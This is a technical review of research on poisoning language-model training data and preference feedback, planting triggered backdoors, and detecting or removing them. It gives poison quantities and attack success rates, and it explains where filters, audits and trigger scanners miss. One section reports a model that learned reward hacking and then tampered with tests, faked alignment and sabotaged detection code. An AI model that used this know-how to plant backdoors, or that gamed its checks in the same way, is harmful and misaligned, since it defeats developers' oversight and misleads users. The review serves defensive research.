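At β = 1, the two methods would give the same answer. At β = 0.1, the penalty for moving away from the starting model has little effect. If the model goes from giving the good response half the time to always giving it, the penalty is β × ln 2, or 0.07, while the average reward rises by about 1.1.

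Real training usually stops before it reaches this optimum. A log-ratio of 22 is less extreme than it sounds, though, because it applies to the whole response, which works out to 0.22 per token over 100 tokens. A bigger limitation is that real datasets seldom have many comparisons for the same prompt, so good comparisons can outweigh a bad one only if the model treats their prompts as similar.

If all 10 bad comparisons contain a trigger phrase and the other 90 don't, then once the model has learned to recognise the phrase, the 90 no longer counteract the 10 when it appears. The loss on those 10 comparisons, −10 log σ(−m), has no minimum and keeps falling as the bad response becomes more likely, so the only limit is how long training lasts.

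### With a trigger and without one

Pathmanathan, Chakraborty and colleagues (2025), in *Is Poisoning a Real Threat to LLM Alignment?*, measured how much poison DPO tolerates in both cases. They reversed the choices in part of a public Anthropic dataset of 42,537 comparisons about harmlessness, trained three models with about 7 billion weights each at β = 0.1, and had GPT-4 rate the harm in the models' responses from 1 to 5. These are the ratings for Llama 2 after five passes, with a trigger:

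| Share of comparisons poisoned | Chosen at random | Chosen for their influence |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0.5% | 2.26 | 3.42 |
| 1% | 2.20 | 3.46 |
| 4% | 3.43 | 4.24 |
| 5% | 2.93 | 4.32 |

The study's finding that poisoning 0.5% of the data is enough applies only to specially selected comparisons. Poisoning randomly chosen ones had about the same effect at 4%. The researchers needed full access to a model already trained on the clean data to make their selection, and the most influential comparisons for Llama 2 were almost entirely different from those for the other two models, so an outside annotator would probably do no better than choosing at random.

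Without a trigger, poisoning was far less efficient. On Mistral 7B, reversing 25% of the comparisons, again selected for influence, had as much effect as reversing 50% at random. This fits the voting argument fairly well, since random reversals should have a limited effect until they approach half of the data, and an attacker who picks the most influential comparisons can reverse fewer.

The argument doesn't explain why the triggered attack needed so many random comparisons. It took 4% of this dataset, or about 1,700 comparisons, while Souly and colleagues used SFT to plant a similar backdoor in Llama 3.1 with about 100 examples. The two studies used different models, learning rates and measures of harm, so the training method may account for only part of the gap. Pathmanathan and colleagues also found that a lower β made the model easier to poison, as we would expect if the reference model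 restrains the attack.

### Poisoning the reward model

In RLHF, a corrupted preference label has to pass through two stages of training to affect the final model. Rando and Tramèr (2023), in *Universal Jailbreak Backdoors from Poisoned Human Feedback*, simulated a malicious annotator who puts a secret word in some prompts and marks the more harmful response as the better one. They aimed to train a model that would obey any harmful request containing that word.

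The reward model was easy to corrupt. Poisoning 212 comparisons, 0.5% of the total, reduced the share of test pairs in which it preferred the safe response from 75% to 44% when the secret word was present. Its accuracy on ordinary prompts hardly changed, even with 10% poisoned, so a developer who tested it in the usual way would not have noticed the poisoning.

Passing the behaviour on to the language model was much harder. For models with up to 13 billion weights, the attacker had to poison about 5% of the comparisons, or roughly 2,100. Rando and Tramèr had expected RLHF to be harder to poison than SFT because the attacker can neither write nor score the responses that the model learns from in RL. A safety-trained model also rarely writes harmful responses, so a corrupted reward model has few to reward. Adding more poison helps the attack because the attacker's prompts are reused in RL,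 so the secret word appears more often in training.

The attack needed less poisoned data when the researchers trained for more passes or limited it to one topic, such as murder. For simplicity, they also left the poisoned comparisons in the data for the earlier SFT stage. They report that the attack also works with clean SFT data, but the 5% figure comes from a model already trained to imitate some harmful responses.

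Pathmanathan and colleagues present DPO as the more vulnerable method. However, when the comparisons to poison were picked at random, attacks on both methods had to poison about 4% to 5% of the same dataset. Choosing which comparisons to poison made the attack on DPO much more effective, while Rando and Tramèr found that a similar selection hardly helped against a reward model.

Theoretical work hasn't settled whether RLHF or DPO is safer. In *Policy Teaching via Data Poisoning in Learning from Human Preferences*, Nika, Nöther and colleagues (2025) worked out how many comparisons an attacker with full knowledge would need to make a simplified model behave in a chosen way. The further the attacker's goal is from the starting model, the more DPO tends to stay near that model compared with RLHF. The proofs cover models far simpler than neural networks, but they suggest that which method is safer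 depends on what the attacker wants.

### Poisoning one stage or both

Developers often use one public dataset twice, running SFT on the chosen responses and training the reward model on the comparisons. An attacker who corrupts that dataset affects both stages. Baumgärtner, Gao and colleagues (2024) studied this in *Best-of-Venom* using best-of-N, a simple form of RL. The model writes 32 responses to each prompt, the reward model picks the best one, and the model trains on those picks. They tried to make an 11-billion-weight model mention one of six companies or groups, such as Coca-Cola or refugees, positively or negatively.

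Adding poisoned comparisons equal to 1% to 5% of the original data succeeded in 18 of 24 cases. An attack counted as successful if mentions kept rising and reached at least 10% of responses after three rounds of RL. On one dataset, all six attacks planting positive mentions produced them in at least 95% of responses. RL strengthened the effect of the poisoned SFT data, and a single round doubled the number of mentions in most cases. Negative mentions were harder to plant.

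This attack used no trigger, so by the voting argument such a small share of poisoned data should have failed. It probably succeeded because the clean comparisons hardly ever mentioned Coca-Cola, and so contained almost no votes against it. Clean data can outvote poison only on questions it covers. A harmlessness dataset contains thousands of votes against harmful answers but few about whether to recommend a soft drink.

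The researchers also estimated what would happen if the attacker poisoned only one stage. When they used a clean reward model to select among the poisoned language model's responses, few of the selected responses mentioned the target until most of the candidates did. They infer that poisoning only the reward model would probably work only if the language model already mentioned the target in more than about 5% of its responses. Neither estimate comes from a full training run with one poisoned stage, but both support the team's advice to use data from different sources for SFT and for the reward model.

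### Feedback from ordinary users

Some companies also train on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings users give chatbot responses. In *LLM Hypnosis*, Hillel, Bhagwat and colleagues (2025) asked whether a user with no other access to the model could exploit these ratings. Their simulated user got the model to state a falsehood and then rated that response highly. The team trained a 7-billion-weight model with KTO, a method related to DPO that uses single ratings instead of pairs.

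In one experiment, 200 of 2,000 ratings supported a false claim about a made-up animal. In a two-option test, the model chose the false claim over the truth 5% of the time before training and 51% to 65% of the time afterwards, depending on how the user had phrased the prompts. In another experiment with fake financial news, adding 100 poisoned ratings to 10,000 clean ones raised the rate from 34% to 73%. The number of poisoned ratings mattered more than their share, as Souly and colleagues found for SFT. This fits the voting argument, since ordinary ratings contain nothing about these claims.

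The attack was much less effective when the model answered in its own words. With the same amounts of poison, the model went back to its original answers about the imaginary animal and the financial news. Even when half of 10,000 ratings were poisoned, only 16% of its open-ended answers contained the falsehood. The exception was insecure code, where 60% of its open-ended answers contained a particular security flaw, perhaps because it could already write such code and the training only had to make it do so more often.

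Hillel and colleagues describe the results for DPO as comparable to those for KTO, but their figures don't support this. With DPO, the model chose the false claim in about 11% of the two-option questions and gave it in 5% of open-ended answers. The experiments show that user ratings can change what a model states as fact, but not that a few hundred ratings would make a commercial chatbot repeat a lie in ordinary conversation.

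### The same attack at both stages

The most direct comparison of the two kinds of training comes from Fu, Sharma and colleagues (2025), in *POISONBENCH*. They trained models to mention Tesla, Starbucks, Trump or immigration whenever a trigger phrase appeared, and carried out the attack either in SFT or in DPO. These figures show how much more often the models mentioned the target than a clean model did, averaged over the four targets:

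| Model | Attack in SFT | Attack in DPO |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Phi-2 | 86% | 4% |
| Llama 3 8B | 95% | 43% |
| Qwen 1.5 14B | 97% | 82% |

SFT was easier to poison than preference-based training in all three models. The difference was very large for Phi-2 but modest for Qwen, so developers can't rely on preference-based training to block an attack.

The protection also varied widely with the attack's target, the trigger phrase and the model. Against Llama 3 8B, the DPO attack succeeded 6% of the time with Tesla as the target and 86% with Trump. When the researchers kept Tesla and changed only the trigger phrase, the rate ranged from 5% to 97%. Across 22 models, the DPO attack's average success rate ranged from under 1% to 82%. Larger models were more vulnerable in the Qwen 2.5 series but less vulnerable in the Yi 1.5 series.

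Fu and colleagues found that the frequency of the planted content rose exponentially with the poisoned share of the data. When the planted content was Tesla and the model was Qwen 1.5 14B, each additional percentage point of poisoned data multiplied that frequency by nearly five. They kept the size of the dataset fixed, so it is unclear whether the share or the number of poisoned comparisons was responsible.

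They also tried four alternatives to DPO, using a different attack that makes a model less helpful or more harmful when the trigger appears. One of them, rDPO, corrects for comparisons that annotators have mislabelled at random. It hardly helped, with an average attack score of 28.6 against 30.0 for DPO, probably because reversed labels that always come with a trigger are not random. IPO had the lowest score, 22.7. Its loss targets a fixed gap between the two responses, whereas DPO keeps widening the gap when all the labels agree, as they do when the trigger is present. But IPO models also behaved less like clean ones when the trigger was absent.

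### Breaking and restoring safety training

An attacker who controls the whole training run can use either SFT or preference-based training to remove a model's safety training, and a developer can use either to restore it. In *The Art of (Mis)alignment*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) tested both removal and restoration on open chat models with 7 to 9 billion weights. They compared four low-compute forms of SFT, including LoRA, with DPO and with ORPO, which adds a preference term to the SFT loss.

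ORPO was the most effective at making models unsafe. It was also the only method that worked well on Gemma 2, which resisted all four forms of SFT. LoRA needed the least data, and 13 examples were enough to make the other three models much less safe. DPO stayed largely ineffective regardless of the amount of data.

The order changed when the team tried to make the models safe again. DPO generally restored the most safety, although it did less well on models that LoRA had made unsafe, and it noticeably reduced Llama 3.1's general ability. Gemma 2 had resisted most of the attacks, but further safety training with LoRA or ORPO could make it less safe.

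Zhang and colleagues explain the pattern by what each loss rewards. Making a model unsafe requires teaching it to write something specific that it would normally refuse to write, and the SFT part of ORPO does this token by token. DPO can make a refusal less likely without making any particular harmful answer likely. When the researchers traced how Gemma 2's layers processed one harmful question, the DPO version had moved from apologising to hesitating, while the ORPO version was moving towards a harmful answer. Restoring safety mainly requires moving a model away from many kinds of harmful response, which suits DPO.

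This explanation is consistent with the DPO loss, but the data also differed. In the attacks, the rejected responses were mostly standard refusals, whereas the data for restoring safety compared many kinds of answer. A second safety dataset also worked less well than the first, so the data may explain some of the method's apparent effect. The team tested the restoring step on only two models and didn't test RLHF because of its cost.

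### Misconduct learned from rewards

RL can also produce broad misconduct without any poisoning. In reward hacking, a model scores well without doing the task, for example by tampering with the tests that check its code. In *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL* (2025), MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic studied what else a model learns from reward hacking. They gave a pretrained model documents describing such tricks, then trained it with RL on real programming tasks where the tricks worked.

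At about the same point that the model learned to cheat, it began to misbehave in tests unrelated to cheating. It pretended to share its developer's aims and cooperated with malicious users. When the researchers asked it to work on code for detecting reward hacking, it tried to sabotage the code 12% of the time. Standard RLHF on chat prompts then made it behave well in chat, but it still misbehaved when it worked as an agent.

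This closely resembles emergent misalignment after SFT on insecure code, even though the model wrote the bad responses itself. A flawed test that rewards cheating has much the same effect as a bad label. Checking the training data for harmful examples before RL wouldn't find this problem, because the model writes the harmful responses during training.

### Which differences are established

The differences between the loss functions are certain because they follow from the mathematics. SFT trains a model to reproduce bad responses as often as they appear in the data, while preference-based training with a small β can almost eliminate a bad response that loses most of its comparisons. This protects a developer well against careless annotators, whose mistakes are scattered among good comparisons on the same questions, but does little against an attacker who uses a trigger or picks a subject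 that the clean data doesn't cover.

It is also fairly well established that an attacker gains more from poisoning an SFT label than from poisoning a comparison. All three models tested at both stages showed this, and separate experiments on SFT, DPO and RLHF support it. The advantage ranged from 15 to 83 percentage points in those three models, so its general size is unknown. None of the attacks on preference data were tested on a model near the size of today's leading systems.

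The evidence doesn't show that RL generally causes less forgetting than SFT, or that RLHF is safer than DPO. Most assistants go through SFT before RLHF or DPO, so a developer who adds preference-based training still has to protect the SFT data. RL can even strengthen a backdoor that the model learned during SFT.

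## Finding poisoned data before training and planted behaviour after it

Developers can't yet reliably detect poisoned data before training or planted behaviour after it. They can read every labelled example beforehand, but they don't know how each one will affect the model. Testing the trained model can miss a backdoor, because only certain prompts trigger it and developers may never think to try them.

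### Filters

A content filter scores each example for signs of harm. A quality filter scores the response on whether it is clear and answers the question, and an anomaly detector scores how unusual the text is for its dataset. The developer picks a cutoff and either removes the examples that score worse or has a person check them.

Furukawa and Oprea (2026), in *The Privacy Fallacy of Crowdsourced Fine-Tuning*, tested three anomaly detectors and a language-model judge on 5,040 clean maths examples mixed with 100 poisoned ones. The poison was meant to make the fine-tuned model reveal questions other users had contributed. As few as 50 poisoned examples raised the share of questions one model reproduced almost word for word from 2.38% to 8.84%.

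Precision is the share of flagged examples that really are poisoned, and recall is the share of poisoned examples that the filter flags. A filter could get perfect recall by flagging everything, so researchers often combine the two in an F1 score, which is high only when both are high:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

The best result came from CVDD, a detector that learns what normal text in the dataset looks like. When given only the responses, it had a precision of 0.369 and a recall of 0.388, for an F1 score of 0.378. It flagged about 103 responses, of which 38 were poisoned, and missed about 60 other poisoned responses. Five of the ten setups found no poison. The language-model judge scored 0.024, and only 1.7% of the examples it flagged were poisoned, about what random selection would give.

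Furukawa and Oprea's test gave the anomaly detectors an advantage by having them flag 2% of the examples, roughly the true share of poison, which a developer wouldn't know. But it put the judge at a disadvantage, because the poisoned examples contained nothing offensive, and a judge should do better on openly harmful answers. Detection was also poor against a different attack, where the four safety filters that Boisvert's team ran on poisoned agent traces caught at most 8%.

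Filters can also flag clean examples in datasets that contain no poison. *GradSentry* (2026), which proposes a filter based on each example's gradient, compared several methods on such datasets. Two competing methods that sort examples into clusters flagged many clean examples in several of the datasets, perhaps because they look for an abnormal group whether or not one exists.

Even a good filter may leave enough poisoned examples for an attack. PoisonForge used ten to poison a task, and a filter that caught 90 out of 100 would leave that many.

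### Human review

None of these experiments measured how many poisoned examples human reviewers catch. Sampling alone limits what reviewers can find in a large dataset. Suppose 100 of 100,000 examples are poisoned, and a reviewer reads 1,000 chosen at random. At a minute each, this takes about 17 hours. On average the sample contains one poisoned example, and it has a 37% chance of containing none.

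Reviewers can save time by reading only what a filter has flagged. In under two hours, they could check the 103 responses that CVDD flagged and put back the clean ones, but they would never see the 60 poisoned ones it missed. They would also have to recognise the poison, and Furukawa and Oprea describe their poisoned examples as resembling ordinary ones from the same field.

### Tracing misconduct back to examples

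A filter that reads text can't tell how an example will change the model, but the example's gradient can. Reddy, Abbas and colleagues (2026), in *Follow the Gradient*, used gradients to look for training examples that push a model towards unsafe behaviour. Let g_e be the gradient of the loss on a training example and g_h the gradient of the loss on a harmful response. After one small training step on the example, with learning rate η, the loss on the harmful response changes by about

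−η (g_h · g_e)

If the two gradients point in similar directions, their dot product is positive, so training on the example makes the harmful response more likely. For instance, if g_h = (2, 1), g_e = (1, 1) and η = 0.01, the dot product is 3 and the loss on the harmful response falls by 0.03.

The method scores each example in a training dataset by how closely its gradient matches the gradients of a set of harmful responses. A full gradient has as many numbers as the model has weights, so Reddy and colleagues used only the last four blocks of layers and compressed each layer's gradient to 64 numbers. Eight high-end processors then took about an hour to handle all 939,343 examples in Tulu 3, a public SFT dataset.

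They first tested the method on emergent misalignment. They collected harmful answers to questions unrelated to coding from a Qwen model and a Mistral model that had become misaligned through training on insecure code. Then they scored 6,000 insecure and 6,000 secure coding examples against those answers. They measured success by AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen insecure example scores higher than a randomly chosen secure one. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1. The AUC was 0.865 for Mistral but only 0.604 for Qwen.

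Even Mistral's AUC of 0.865 is less useful than it sounds when bad examples are rare. If the scores of good and bad examples follow bell curves of equal width, a cutoff that wrongly flags 1% of the good examples would catch about 22% of the bad ones at Mistral's AUC and under 3% at Qwen's. The test also used models that were already misbehaving, along with their own harmful answers, so it mostly shows what an investigator could do after discovering a problem.

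Reddy and colleagues also tried the method as a filter before training. They scored Tulu 3 against 43,469 unsafe responses from another public dataset, removed the 20% of examples with the highest scores, and fine-tuned three small models on the rest. To test the models' safety, they used an automated attack that searches for a string of characters that makes the model comply with a harmful request. It succeeded at these rates:

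| Model | All of Tulu 3 | Judge removed 20% | Gradient method removed 20% |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen 3 1.7B | 47.7% | 47.3% | 37% |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 38% | 39% | 30% |
| Olmo 2 1B | 48% | 46% | 41% |

Using a language-model judge to rate the text for safety made almost no difference, while the gradient method helped all three models and mostly preserved their other abilities. The gradients came from a Qwen model with only 0.6 billion weights, so a developer may not need to recompute them for each model.

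The removed examples included failed Python runs, simple coding tasks and arithmetic word problems, and rarely looked dangerous. Reddy and colleagues suggest that the direct answers in these examples may teach a model to comply immediately, but they call the patterns only suggestive. Nobody knows how many of the roughly 188,000 removed examples were harmful, so the experiment gives no error rate for individual examples.

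The researchers didn't test the filter on deliberately poisoned data. The filter also needs samples of the misconduct it is meant to detect, and samples of general unsafe behaviour may not help it find a backdoor that makes a model leak passwords or praise a company.

### Auditing a model for a poisoned task

After training, an auditor can compare the fine-tuned model with the model it started from. Sun, Nita-Rotaru and Oprea (2026), in *Localize-and-Detect*, do this for task-level poisoning, where there is no trigger phrase to find. Their method needs only a list of tasks to test and the two models' outputs and next-token probabilities. They used 141 tasks with 4,229 prompts in total.

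In the first stage, the original model continues each prompt for up to 64 tokens. Both models then read this same text, and at each position the program compares their next-token probabilities, p and q, using the Jensen-Shannon divergence:

JS = ½ KL(p ‖ m) + ½ KL(q ‖ m), where m = (p + q)/2

The divergence is 0 when the two models give every word the same probability, and reaches its maximum of ln 2, or about 0.69, when they give no probability to any of the same words. If the original model gives a word a probability of 0.01, the fine-tuned model gives it 0.5, and both put the rest on the same other word, the divergence is 0.19. The program averages the divergence over each task and forwards the three tasks with the highest averages.

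Ordinary fine-tuning also changes a model's predictions, so the second stage samples 90 written responses per task from each model and searches for words or phrases that recur in the fine-tuned model's responses but never appear in the original's. If any of these appears in at least 60% of the fine-tuned model's responses, the audit reports the task as poisoned and lists them.

Sun and colleagues tested this on 108 versions of Llama 3.1 8B, each poisoned with 10, 30 or 50 examples. The attack succeeded in 53 of them, meaning the planted content appeared in at least 60% of responses on the targeted task. The audit identified the right task for 45 of those 53 models, and for 56 of all 108. It also flagged one of 30 clean models, because the phrase "make sure" had become common in that model's summaries of dialogues.

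That false-alarm rate is low, but poisoned models may be rare. If a company audited 1,000 models and ten had been successfully poisoned, the audit would catch eight or nine of them and raise about 33 false alarms. A person would have to judge whether the suspicious phrases mattered, which is easy with a phrase like "make sure" but may be harder with others.

Most of the attacks the audit missed were weak, with the planted content appearing in less than 60% of responses. The audit also works less well when the fine-tuning data covers many of the tasks on its list, because ordinary training then changes the model on many of them. When Sun and colleagues raised the number of clean training tasks from 20 to 40 or 100, the audit named the right task for at most 2 of 12 models, down from 8. Passing on ten tasks instead of three brought this back to 8, but required generating 3.3 times as many responses.

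The auditor also has to include the poisoned task in the list. When the researchers left it out, the audit classified 100 of the 108 models as clean. Skipping the first stage and checking all 141 tasks for recurring phrases wrongly flagged 21 of the 30 clean models. Access to the models' internal activations helped little. The study also describes one earlier attack that evades the audit altogether.

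### Scanning for a trigger

For backdoors with a trigger, the best-known tool is a scanner from Microsoft. Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues (2026), in *The Trigger in the Haystack*, designed it for auditors who have a model's weights but don't know the trigger, the planted behaviour or whether there is a backdoor at all. It relies on their finding that poisoned models memorise poisoned examples especially well. The scanner works in four steps:

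1. It gives the model only the formatting that normally comes before a user's message and lets the model continue. Repeating this with 510 settings for choosing tokens produces 510 texts, some of which may reproduce training examples.
2. It looks for strings that recur in those texts, since a trigger appears in every poisoned example.
3. It puts each candidate string in front of ordinary prompts and scores the model's reaction. With a real trigger, the rest of the prompt has unusually little connection to the trigger in the model's attention layers, and the output becomes more predictable and differs from the normal output.
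4. It compares full responses with and without the best candidates, then reports a ranked list of possible triggers and an overall score.

The scanner doesn't have to find the exact trigger, because part of the trigger is often enough to set off the planted behaviour. In one very small model, a single token from the trigger did so about half the time.

According to *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026), the scanner found 36 of 41 models with a backdoor that produces one fixed output, and flagged none of 13 clean models. With so few clean models, the true false-alarm rate could be as high as about 20%. The scanner also found a working trigger in most of the six models that wrote insecure code. Microsoft itself says that backdoors with varied outputs are harder to find and recommends using the scanner alongside other defences.

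Sun and colleagues tested the scanner independently and got weaker results. It flagged two of four models with a trigger, and in both cases the trigger had appeared in more than half of the 510 texts. It flagged none of 18 models with task-level poisoning, which scored no higher than clean models. The texts from all 18 contained fragments of the planted content, so the models had memorised some of the poison, but there was no trigger for the scanner to reconstruct.

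The memorisation that Microsoft's scanner relies on also varies between backdoors. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) studied a model with a backdoor that responds to obsession with a fictional franchise such as Harry Potter. Only one of 512 texts sampled from the model was related to the backdoor. The sampling procedure was simpler than Microsoft's, so this tests the idea behind the scanner and not the full tool.

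Hughes, Xing and colleagues (2026), in *ToxScreen*, built a much larger test with about 800 backdoored models of 1 to 70 billion weights. They assumed the auditor has the model's weights and knows which behaviour to worry about, such as answering harmful requests. Their most successful method was to add each of about 24,000 candidate strings to about 150 prompts and rank the strings by how often the behaviour appeared. The real trigger stood out wherever the backdoor worked well.

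However, the researchers had put the real trigger on the list. The result shows that an auditor would recognise a trigger after trying it, but a real auditor might never try it. Testing the list takes about 3.6 million responses per model, and 24,000 tokens can form 576 million two-token phrases. Gradient-based searches never found the trigger, but kept finding other strings that made the model misbehave. Hughes and colleagues conclude that no method reliably finds every backdoor, although a model that is unusually easy to manipulate deserves suspicion.

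A developer can also try to catch the behaviour as it happens, without finding the trigger. One way is to use probes, which are simple classifiers that read a model's activations. *Compositional Threat Analysis* cites probes that separated imminent misbehaviour from normal behaviour with an AUC above 0.99. Those tests used models that researchers had given backdoors, and the same probe may not work on another model or against an attacker who trained the model to evade it.

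### Examples that do harm only in a mixture

Filters, human reviewers and gradient tracing assess training examples one at a time. Clarke and colleagues found that this approach can miss a backdoor, because some poisoned examples have little effect alone but a strong effect when mixed with clean data. They call this homeopathic learning, after the belief that dilution makes a remedy stronger.

In their main experiment, the researchers told Qwen3-8B to answer only in German and had it continue lists of numbers for a user called Michael. The lists contained no German, but a model can pass on a trait through unrelated data (subliminal learning). The researchers then fine-tuned fresh copies of the same model on 5,000 of these lists and asked the copies ordinary questions. The copies never answered in German, even when the question mentioned Michael.

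Next, they added 100,000 clean lists for users with other names or no name. The model had written these without the German instruction. Copies trained on the mixture answered in German 72% of the time when the prompt mentioned Michael, and never when it didn't.

The extra training steps don't explain this. When the researchers trained on the 5,000 poisoned lists alone for as many steps as the full mixture, the model never answered in German. Even 100,000 poisoned lists without clean ones produced German at most 4% of the time. When they kept the total at 30,000 lists, the model answered in German most often (58.7% of the time) when 30% of the lists were poisoned, and never when all or none were.

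Another experiment shows that the effect doesn't depend on subliminal learning. Clarke and colleagues fine-tuned models on 600 examples in which a user named Michael asked for the name of a bird and got an outdated name from an 1838 book. They counted how often the models answered general questions like someone from the 19th century. For Qwen3-8B, the rate was 8.1% with these examples alone and 71.9% after the team added 20,000 examples in which other users got still-current names from the same book. The language model that judged the answers was lenient, so the rise is better evidence than the exact rates.

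In the third experiment, the poisoned examples showed an assistant gaming the grading of its work after a system prompt told it to care only about passing (a form of inoculation prompting). The clean examples showed honest answers under a normal prompt. Every training set had 970 examples. When all 970 were poisoned, 6.7% of answers to unrelated questions were misaligned under the cheating prompt, close to the original model's 4.3%. When only 194 were poisoned, the rate was 15.7%. Under the normal prompt it stayed at 4.5%, so a developer who tested only that prompt would have missed the increase.

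### Why clean data can strengthen the poison

Clarke and colleagues offer an explanation based on ridge regression, a method that fits data while keeping the coefficients small. In the number experiment, every poisoned example has two features that could explain the German trait: the task (continuing a list) and the trigger (Michael). The regression predicts the amount of the trait in a response as

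trait = β_task × task + β_trigger × trigger

The task feature has strength φ whenever the prompt asks for a list, and the trigger feature has strength s whenever the prompt mentions Michael. The trait is 1 in poisoned examples and 0 in clean ones. The fit minimises the squared errors plus a penalty, λ(β_task² + β_trigger²), which keeps the trained model close to the original.

They assume that the model represents the task much more strongly than a single name. With s = 1, φ = 5.48 and λ = 1,500, which match the constants they use for illustration, there are two simple ways to fit the poisoned examples:

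- Attributing the whole trait to the task needs β_task = 1/5.48, with a penalty of 1,500/5.48² = 50.
- Attributing the whole trait to the trigger needs β_trigger = 1, with a penalty of 1,500.

When all the training data is poisoned, a general trait and one limited to the training task fit the data equally well. Training favours the task-specific trait because it is easier to learn. The trait then doesn't appear in answers to ordinary questions, because they don't ask for a list of numbers as the training task does.

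Adding 100,000 clean lists raises the error of the explanation that the task caused the trait. If it did, these lists would show the trait too. They don't, so each one adds an error of 1, bringing the total to 100,050. The total error for the trigger explanation is still 1,500. The fit therefore shifts to the trigger, and the trait appears whenever a question mentions Michael.

The best fit divides the trait between the two. With n_p poisoned and n_c clean examples, the share that goes to the trigger is

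L = 1 / (1 + c/n_p + c/(a + q n_c))

Here a = λ/φ² = 50 and c = λ/s² = 1,500, the two penalties above. The number q measures how closely the clean tasks match the poisoned ones, from 0 for unrelated tasks to 1 for the same task. With q = 1, the formula gives:

| Poisoned examples | Clean examples | Share attributed to the task | Share attributed to the trigger (L) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 5,000 | 0 | 96% | 3% |
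| 5,000 | 1,000 | 52% | 37% |
| 5,000 | 10,000 | 10% | 69% |
| 5,000 | 100,000 | 1% | 76% |
| 500 | 100,000 | under 1% | 25% |

L does not measure how often the model answers in German, so its closeness to the measured 72% is a coincidence. But the formula does explain the pattern, including why no amount of clean data helps when there are too few poisoned examples.

Measurements inside the network support the explanation. In a model trained only on poisoned lists, Clarke and colleagues found that prompts mentioning Michael moved the activations 100 units in the direction associated with answering in German. In a model trained on the mixture, such prompts moved them 600 units. Prompts with other names moved the first model's activations 51 units in the same direction, as we would expect if it had linked some of the trait to something other than Michael. These measurements come from only two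 models.

The regression is too simple to explain every result. According to the formula, poisoned examples alone can never raise L above 3.2%, yet training Gemma 3 4B on about 50,000 of them and no clean data was enough to make it answer in German. All the language-model experiments used two small models, nearly always with LoRA. In the few runs with full fine-tuning, the model also learned the backdoor but usually lost it later in training.

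### When clean data matters, and what to test

In research that Anthropic carried out with the UK's AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute, Souly and colleagues found that a hundred times as much clean data barely changed how well a backdoor worked. The two results are compatible because the poisoned examples in this study showed the planted behaviour openly, on the same kind of prompt later used to test for it. The model therefore didn't have to carry a trait over from number lists to conversation.

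The refusals without a trigger in the experiments on harmful requests already supplied the contrast that Clarke and colleagues had to add. The formula suggests that more clean data adds little once there is enough contrast. In the table, going from 10,000 to 100,000 clean examples raises L only from 69% to 76%.

Most of a developer's clean data is also unrelated to the poison, and unrelated data has a much weaker effect. In the cheating experiment, replacing the clean examples with school maths problems left misalignment at 6.0%, while replacing them with general instructions raised it only to 9.7%. Very large amounts of clean data can even weaken the poison. With 500 poisoned lists, German answers became less common once most training batches contained no poisoned list.

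So if a model fine-tuned only on a suspicious batch of data behaves well, an auditor still can't conclude that the batch is safe. A better test is to fine-tune one model on the planned mixture and another on the same mixture without the batch, then compare them. This requires an extra training run for each batch, so a developer might reserve it for suppliers it doesn't know well. Testing several proportions would also help, because the effect was strongest at intermediate ones.

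The auditor should ask both models questions unrelated to the training task. Some of the questions should include whatever sets the batch apart, such as its system prompt, its template or a name that keeps appearing. An approximate match may be enough. In the cheating experiment, a system prompt that only resembled the original produced misaligned answers about 10% of the time, twice the untrained model's rate.

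Developers who combine responses from several specialist models need to be especially careful. If a medical specialist model has a hidden fault, a model trained on the combined data could learn to show that fault only on medical questions, because the other specialists' responses don't have it. Tests that leave out medicine would then miss it. Clarke and colleagues suggest removing or standardising features that reveal an example's source before mixing the data, but they haven't tested whether this works.

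## What limits or removes planted behaviour

Detection misses so much poisoned data that developers also need measures that work without finding it. Several such measures make a model behave well in ordinary tests, but behaviour that depends on a trigger often survives them, and later training can strengthen it.

### Limiting what each supplier contributes

The simplest precaution is to limit how much of the data any one outsider can write. In the poisoning experiments, ten examples could poison a task that was rare in the developer's data, and planting a backdoor in an agent took about 100 to 1,000. A fixed limit on the number of examples is therefore safer than a percentage, since a limit of 1% per supplier would still allow 1,000 examples in a dataset of 100,000.

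The limit should also apply to each task separately, because the attacker in PoisonForge supplied every example of the targeted task. If a second supplier had written half the poems, the best-fitting model would have included the planted content about half as often. This works only if the two suppliers' prompts are indistinguishable. If one supplier uses a different template, the model can learn to treat that template as a trigger. Nobody seems to have measured how much limits like these help.

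They also do nothing about a backdoor already in the base model. Hu, Hu and colleagues planted one through pretraining text in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* (2026). They recommend preferring trusted sources to anonymous web pages, but point out that a filter would have to catch nearly all the poison, because a very small amount is enough to plant a backdoor. Wang and colleagues suggest that developers prioritise checking the data they use near the end of training.

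### Mixing in good examples

Developers can also add examples of good behaviour to the fine-tuning data. *In-Training Defenses against Emergent Misalignment in Language Models* (2025) tested this on models fine-tuned on bad examples of a narrow kind. Adding good examples reduced broad misconduct, but adding more of them made the models' answers less coherent. Choosing the examples carefully solved this problem, and the best selection method worked with as little as 5% added data. *Conditional misalignment* (Dubiński, Betley and colleagues, 2026) describes this method as picking examples to which an aligned model assigns a high probability and a misaligned model assigns a low one.

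In the same study, penalising the model for moving away from its original predictions also reduced broad misconduct, but the model learned its narrow task less well. That task was harmful in these tests, but it stood in for whatever a developer wants to teach.

### Inoculation prompting

In inoculation prompting, the developer keeps the bad training responses but adds an instruction to behave badly, then removes the instruction when the model goes into use.

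Tan, Woodruff and colleagues (2025) give a harmless example in *Inoculation Prompting*. They fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on maths answers written in Spanish and in capital letters, and the model learned both habits. They then trained a fresh copy with "You always speak in Spanish" in front of every training example. When prompted without that instruction, the new model answered in English, but still often in capitals.

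The SFT gradient suggests why. Suppose the instruction raises the probability of the first Spanish word from 0.01 to 0.9. The push on that word's logit then falls from 0.99 to 0.1, so training does little to make the model more likely to write Spanish in general. The model still gives the capitals low probability, so it still learns them. Tan and colleagues offer much the same explanation.

Wichers, Ebtekar and colleagues (2025) found some support for this in another paper called *Inoculation Prompting*. In four tests, the instructions that best drew out the bad behaviour before training also tended to work best during it, with correlations of 0.57 to 0.90. But the explanation is incomplete. In a fifth test, they trained a base model on code that passed one visible test and failed on other inputs. None of their instructions made the model cheat beforehand, yet inoculation still reduced cheating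 after training. With two of the four instructions, the model wrote more correct solutions after training than before, although all the training code cheated.

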